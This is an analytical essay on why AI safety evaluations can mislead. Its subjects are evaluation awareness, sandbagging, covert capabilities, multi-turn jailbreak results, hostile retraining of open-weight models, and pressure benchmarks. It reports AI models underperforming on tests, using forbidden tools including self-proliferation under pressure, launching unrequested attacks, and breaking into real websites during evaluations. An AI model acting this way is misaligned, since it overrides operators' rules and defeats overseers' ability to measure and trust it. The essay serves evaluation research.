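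The usefulness of this check depends on how often a model puts such things into words. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI figures showing that Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. If those figures are comparable, the model mentioned about 3% of the tests it recognised. Suppose it would mention sandbagging equally rarely, and a review of 1,000 transcripts found no mention of it. By the rule of three, the rate of mentioned sandbagging would be below 0.3%, but the rate of all sandbagging could be as high as 10%. Anthropic's reasoning therefore works fairly well against widespread sandbagging, but the review could easily miss sandbagging confined to a few important tests. Mowshowitz worries that the check will stop working just when models become dangerous enough for it to matter.

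A central claim of Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning something harmful without revealing it in their reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that it relies on tests that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise too. Redwood Research, a safety research group, similarly considers the existing tests of covert capabilities weak because models probably recognise them, testers may not have drawn out the full ability, and the models could be sandbagging.

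The circularity is less of a problem if developers test every generation of models. A model has to gain covert abilities before it can use them to hide anything, and models that are only beginning to gain them will probably hide them badly. Testers might then see scores on covert tasks rise while they can still trust those scores. This works only if abilities grow gradually and testers drew them out in the earlier models. In a pilot report on the risks of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) admitted that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of these abilities.

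Another response is to make tests harder to recognise. Kumari reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from records of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure. When Claude Opus 4.8 said more often than recent models that it thought it was being tested, Anthropic relied partly on a trial period of internal use and on test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Mowshowitz comments in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this avoids relying on the affected tests more than it solves the problem of recognition. That may be the right approach, because a model doing useful work has less reason to underperform, so its results at work are a helpful check on its test scores, at least for skills the work requires. Work at an AI company may exercise programming and research skills, but it gives much less opportunity to observe whether the model can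 help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic also plans to keep monitoring models in use, which doesn't depend on tests being realistic. But monitoring has failed too. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of the company's evaluations and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI.

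### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart claim that tests can't set an upper bound on ability, mainly because they doubt the second and fourth premises. Testers see results only from the methods they have tried, and a method nobody has invented yet might work on an existing model.

They add that a model can learn during a task. A system that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from documents it reads or from its own mistakes. If so, even a careful test of the separate parts could miss an ability that appears only when the system works on the whole task.

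This seems right as a claim about everything a system could ever do. But a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs a narrower claim about a particular actor, budget and period. For example, a developer might claim that a small group with $50,000 and no access to the model's parameters could not use it to break into a hardened network within the next six months. The developer can give its testers several times that budget, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the ability to train it further. If the testers still fail, the developer has some reason to think that the group would fail too. This reasoning requires the testers to be better than the group at drawing out the model's capabilities, but they don't have to find everything it can do.

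Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for human misuse, but object that developers don't yet meet the conditions. Current testers are very likely to overlook some threats or draw out too little of a model's ability. Their advantage also disappears if an attacker steals the model, and AI companies' security is far from strong enough to rule that out. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but may not be able to match a state, whose abilities are secret. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, attackers have much the same access as the testers and can keep trying new methods indefinitely, so a bound that lasts six months doesn't help much.

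Anthropic made a claim of the narrower kind in its February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The claim covered the next three months and allowed for modest improvements to the model's scaffolding or tools. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

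The claim has a clear scope, which doesn't include larger improvements in tools or anything after the third month. The evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Staff who work with a model every day may have tried more ways of using it than any formal test would, which supports the second premise. But only 16 people were asked, they all work for the company whose model they were judging, and they had to guess how much the model would gain from better tools.

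Experience after release can provide a further check, because many more people then try to get the most out of a model. In its review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it was more confident in its conclusion partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. Public use provides useful evidence about methods that ordinary users might discover. But this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, and an attacker who found a dangerous use would have good reason to keep it secret.

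Naming an actor helps much less when the actor is the AI system itself, because testers who can outspend human attackers may still not match the system's own use of its abilities. Further training on examples of the task can sometimes counter sandbagging by bringing out an ability that the system was not showing. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, this requires examples to train on. Testers would have none for a kind of software flaw that only the system has discovered.

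## Tests that leave out pressure and adversaries

Even a test that draws out everything a system can do usually takes place in calm conditions. The model gets a clear task and working tools, nobody tries to turn it to a harmful purpose, and nobody has altered it. In use, a deadline may be close and the permitted way of doing the job may not work. A user may want help with an attack. Someone with a copy of the model's parameters may have trained it to stop refusing, or to be better at something dangerous. These conditions affect different judgements:

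| What a calm test leaves out | What it can change | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the system, such as a deadline, a blocked goal or threatened failure | How often the system chooses a harmful action | Thresholds and risk assessments about what a system does by itself |
| A person trying to misuse the system | How often the system helps despite its safeguards | Whether the safeguards for a model past a threshold are strong enough |
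| An attacker who modifies the system | Its refusals and its ability | Thresholds for ability, if attackers could obtain or retrain the model |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, concerns what someone with basic training could do with a model's help. Time pressure doesn't add to a model's knowledge of chemistry, so testers checking for CB-1 need strong elicitation rather than a stressful scenario.

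To cause harm on its own, a system must be able to act harmfully and also choose to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore doesn't rely only on its claim about covert capabilities, and argues separately that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It makes a further argument about misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the kind a test without pressure could most easily miss.

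### Ability and propensity in one figure

Propensity is how often a system does something it is able to do, in given circumstances. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from a measure of specific capabilities. For harm that a system causes by itself, the two combine:

P(harm) = P(the system tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

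In September 2026, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* described a fully simulated AISI test with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra might attempt attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it might succeed more often when it tries. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%, and the difference would come entirely from ability. Counting attempted attacks as well as completed ones would distinguish these explanations. For someone worried about the damage, the share of all runs with a completed attack is still the relevant measure.

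### How conduct changes under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models take a forbidden action when the permitted one stops working. In each of its 979 scenarios, a model acted as an agent with a job to finish. The scenarios covered hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a system copying itself or gaining resources without permission). The model had two tools and was told that either would finish the job. One was safe, while the rules forbade the other and explained the damage it would do. Both tools were simulated, so a model could choose a dangerous action that it lacked the skill to carry out in reality. This lets testers look for a harmful propensity before the matching ability appears.

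The safe tool failed every time, with an error message saying that the agent had not caused the fault. The agent then received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, from increasingly senior senders. Each series used one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own survival, the prospect of more power, or weak oversight. The score was the share of scenarios in which the agent ever used the forbidden tool.

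Before any pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of scenarios, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, used it in 57.8%. At the highest level of pressure, the average across all the models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. The models almost always said the forbidden tools were unsafe when asked, so quizzing them on the rules would not have predicted their behavior.

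The scores might have risen somewhat even without the pressure, because a model can go through as many as 13 rounds, including the first one without pressure, and could use the forbidden tool in any of them. If the chance were a constant 2.2% per round, the chance of having used the tool at least once would reach 25% by the last round. A fair comparison would give some agents the same number of rounds with neutral messages instead of pressure. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though, because Sehwag and colleagues report that harmful choices often came immediately after the pressure began.

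If pressure has a large effect, calm tests can't show which models are vulnerable to it. Suppose two models both choose a harmful action in 2% of calm runs, but under pressure one does so 10% of the time and the other 60%. No number of calm runs could distinguish the two. Under pressure, five runs without a harmful choice would be about 58 times as likely from the steadier model as from the other.

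### Harmful conduct in an ordinary capability test

Models can also behave badly when testers aren't trying to provoke them. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a hacking evaluation that its *Incident Report* describes as routine. Agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (8%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts alone don't show how much more often Mythos 5 did this, since that depends on how many runs each model had.

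AISI gave the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters because it was trying to find the limits of their ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI also listed the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online as a possible contributing factor. A released model with its safeguards on and clear instructions might have a much lower rate than 8%. Even under AISI's conditions, the margin of error is roughly 4% to 15% because there were only 122 runs.

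The rate in Anthropic's records is far lower. The three break-ins mentioned earlier came from about 141,000 test transcripts, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case.

The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. They don't count quite the same thing, because AISI's figure covers unsanctioned actions of any kind against real people and organisations. The models, tasks and instructions also differed. Neither figure is a general propensity of Claude models to misbehave, because that propensity depends on the circumstances.

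### Random tests and deliberate searches

A test made up of ordinary situations can miss dangerous ones because they are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in AI systems simpler than today's language models, comparing random testing with a deliberate search for failures. One kind of agent drove a simulated car on computer-generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. Another controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell over.

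A random test draws starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, from their normal range. The guided search learns which conditions are risky from records of training, when earlier versions of the agent failed more often. It draws a batch of conditions, runs the agent on the one that looks most dangerous, and repeats until the agent fails. A related method estimates the overall failure rate by testing risky conditions more often than they would normally occur.

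| Aim of the test | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash (median agent) | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one fall (median agent) | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

The median balancing agent had trained for about 300,000 runs. Random testing would need slightly more runs than that for a 95% chance of seeing it fall once, so a team that did fewer test runs than training runs could easily conclude that it never fell.

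Uesato and colleagues also tested 50 versions of the balancing agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the test couldn't rank those 36. The guided method quickly found falls among the weaker versions, and it selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

A search finds far more failures than ordinary use would produce, so its raw failure rate is too high. The researchers correct for this by weighting each run:

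weight = chance of the situation in normal use ÷ chance of the situation in the test

If the test uses a track 1,000 times as often as it normally comes up, each crash on it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The average of the weighted results is then an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate. However, the search relies on the final agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If training has removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the search may find nothing.

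Evaluators can apply the same weighting to pressure tests. Suppose a model meets a blocked goal and a tight deadline in one task out of 1,000, and acts harmfully in 40% of those tasks but in only one calm task out of 100,000. In a million tasks, it would act harmfully about 400 times under pressure and 10 times in calm conditions, so the rare situation would account for nearly all the harm. A developer could use usage records to estimate how often that situation arises.

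The calculation doesn't work for misuse, because an attacker chooses the situation. A weakness that ordinary users would encounter once in a million requests may be the one an attacker uses every time. Testers therefore need to know how well the safeguards hold against someone looking for weaknesses, which an average over ordinary requests doesn't show.

### Single requests and whole conversations

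In many safety tests, testers send a fixed list of harmful requests, one at a time, and count the refusals. They don't search for requests that the model would fail to refuse. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The company recommends simulated conversations in which a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. According to Business Standard, Anthropic fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

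If one inappropriate reply fails the whole test, the score depends on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of an inappropriate reply each time would fail 2% of tests with one reply, 10% with five and 33% with twenty. Two developers could therefore report very different failure rates for equally careful models, so a published rate needs to include the number of replies per test.

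Refusal rates on harmful requests don't distinguish a model that refuses every question about biology from one that can tell which questions are harmful, since both get full marks. Anthropic recommends adding harmless requests to separate the two. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up when someone tries to overcome them.

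Scores on single requests can also rank models in the wrong order. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single requests and with longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single requests and 73% in longer conversations. The rate rose about ninefold for GPT-5.4, to nearly 25%, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Claude models.

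Amazon's Nova 2 Lite showed the opposite pattern, with a relatively high rate on single requests but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations, at about 8%. No standard correction to the single-request scores could have predicted both Gemini's result and Nova's. The sizes of these gaps depend on Cisco's choice of requests and attacks, and Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject. However, research at EPFL, a Swiss university, had broadly similar results. Some models completed harmful tasks about twice as often in conversations as in single-request tests, according to Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*.

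### Why knowledge, resistance and harm need separate tests

A model's resistance to misuse doesn't show how much damage it could do if that resistance failed. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure three things separately. They estimate a model's hazardous knowledge by applying item response theory to its answers to multiple-choice questions. They measure its resistance by having an AI agent play an attacker over several rounds of conversation. Finally, they ask it open-ended harmful questions, record how often it complies, and grade how useful its answers would be to someone who wanted to cause harm.

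Each measure would be misleading on its own. Measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, because a model that knows dangerous facts may refuse to share them. Measuring only resistance can understate it, since a model might refuse almost every time but give a highly usable answer when it doesn't. The severity of the answers is hard to interpret without the compliance rate, because it covers only the requests the model answered.

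Even together, compliance rate and severity don't always show which of two models is more dangerous. Suppose model A complies with 1% of harmful requests, with an average severity of 80 out of 100, while model B complies with 20%, with an average severity of 30. Averaged over all requests, counting refusals as zero, B scores much worse, at 6 to A's 0.8. But if only severe answers are useful for a weapon, A is the greater danger, because someone who made 300 independent requests to it would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

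Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they complied. The correlations between knowledge, resistance and usability ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. These estimates are imprecise because only 12 models were tested, and even the highest is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.86. Still, a model's rank on one measure did not determine its rank on another.

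Over the 41 months in which the models came out, knowledge rose in every model family. Resistance improved in some families but not in others, and the severity of answers stayed within an 8.6-point range. A developer could therefore improve its refusals from one model to the next while the consequences of a successful attack stayed much the same.

FUSE's severity scores can't show where a model stands relative to a danger threshold. Three experts largely agreed with one another, but the AI judge that produced the scores rated answers 18.4 points higher than the experts did for harm and 23.8 points higher for resistance. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. They also leave out long autonomous tasks, so a good FUSE profile gives no evidence of how a model behaves when its own goal is blocked.

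*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of 373 studies. It recommends reporting capability and behavioural robustness separately, and stating in advance how many attempts an attacker gets. Without that number, readers couldn't tell a test that allows 300 requests, as in the example above, from one that allows a single request.

### Ability after hostile training

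Some of the resistance that FUSE measures comes from filters the company runs around the model. Jin and colleagues count the filters' blocks separately from the model's own refusals and find that these blocks reached 78.6% in the most extreme case. Someone running their own copy of the model would not face those filters and might also be able to train away its refusals.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish test results with and without safeguards. Testing with safeguards shows whether they work. Removing them shows how dangerous the model would be if they failed or if someone stole its parameters. A weak model may look safe even with poor safeguards, which may then be inadequate for its more capable successor.

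Testing a model without its safeguards still doesn't show how much more capable a hostile expert could make it through further training. OpenAI examined this for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters it planned to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it for dangerous capabilities. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability level in both areas. It might have added slightly to the biological capability that other open models already gave the public. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

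Testing the retrained model gives much better evidence about an open model than testing the version the company intends to publish, because an attacker would use a retrained model. But the conclusion depends on two comparisons. The first is that the retrained model was weaker than o3, and the second is that o3 was below the High threshold, which critics faulted OpenAI for not explaining.

The first comparison depends on how well OpenAI's team trained the model. The team probably had more expertise and computing power than most attackers did in 2025. That advantage may not last, because the parameters are now public. For a model that stays on the company's servers, hostile training matters mainly if someone steals the parameters or if the company lets customers train the model.

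### Whether pressure scenarios exaggerate

Critics object that pressure scenarios are contrived and make models look more dangerous than they are. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), makes a related case about studies of scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. The paper compares these studies to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

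PropensityBench avoids the problem of anecdotes because it covers thousands of cases and uses a fixed definition of failure. It is still contrived, because the safe tool never works and the model can complete the job only by breaking the rules. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that testers can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tried.

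Some evidence suggests that tests exaggerate how badly models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Anthropic reran one of its hacking incidents as a simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better if they had thought it was real.

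A stress test has a different purpose from a survey of ordinary use. In 2025 OpenAI cautioned that results from deliberately difficult tests are not directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. A harmful choice in such a test shows that the model will make that choice in at least one kind of situation, much as success on a capability test shows that it can do a task. The test does not show how often that situation arises, which records of use can help to estimate.

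A model can also do real harm while believing it is in a simulation. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. If a model acts harmfully whenever it thinks nothing is real, any error about where it is running can cause real damage.

Even an exaggerated score can be useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. A developer could therefore use a pressure test to check whether a new model behaves better than the last, but would need other evidence to estimate how often either will cause harm.

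Testers are also trying to make the scenarios more realistic. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of the work that AI companies give their models internally, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds measures to make an automated auditing tool's scenarios harder for models to recognise as tests. Greater realism is most useful if developers also measure how much the remaining artificiality affects the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's latest system card gives little or no estimate of this effect. The card reports signs that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

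Suppose such an audit found harmful conduct in 1% of all transcripts, and none in the 43% affected by awareness. If the model behaved well in that 43% only because it recognised the test, and would otherwise have behaved as it did in the rest, the true rate would be about 1.8%. If instead it misbehaved only in transcripts where it thought nothing was real, the true rate could be close to zero. Developers could tell these cases apart by publishing separate rates of harmful conduct for transcripts with and without signs of awareness, and by checking whether the two groups contained similar scenarios.
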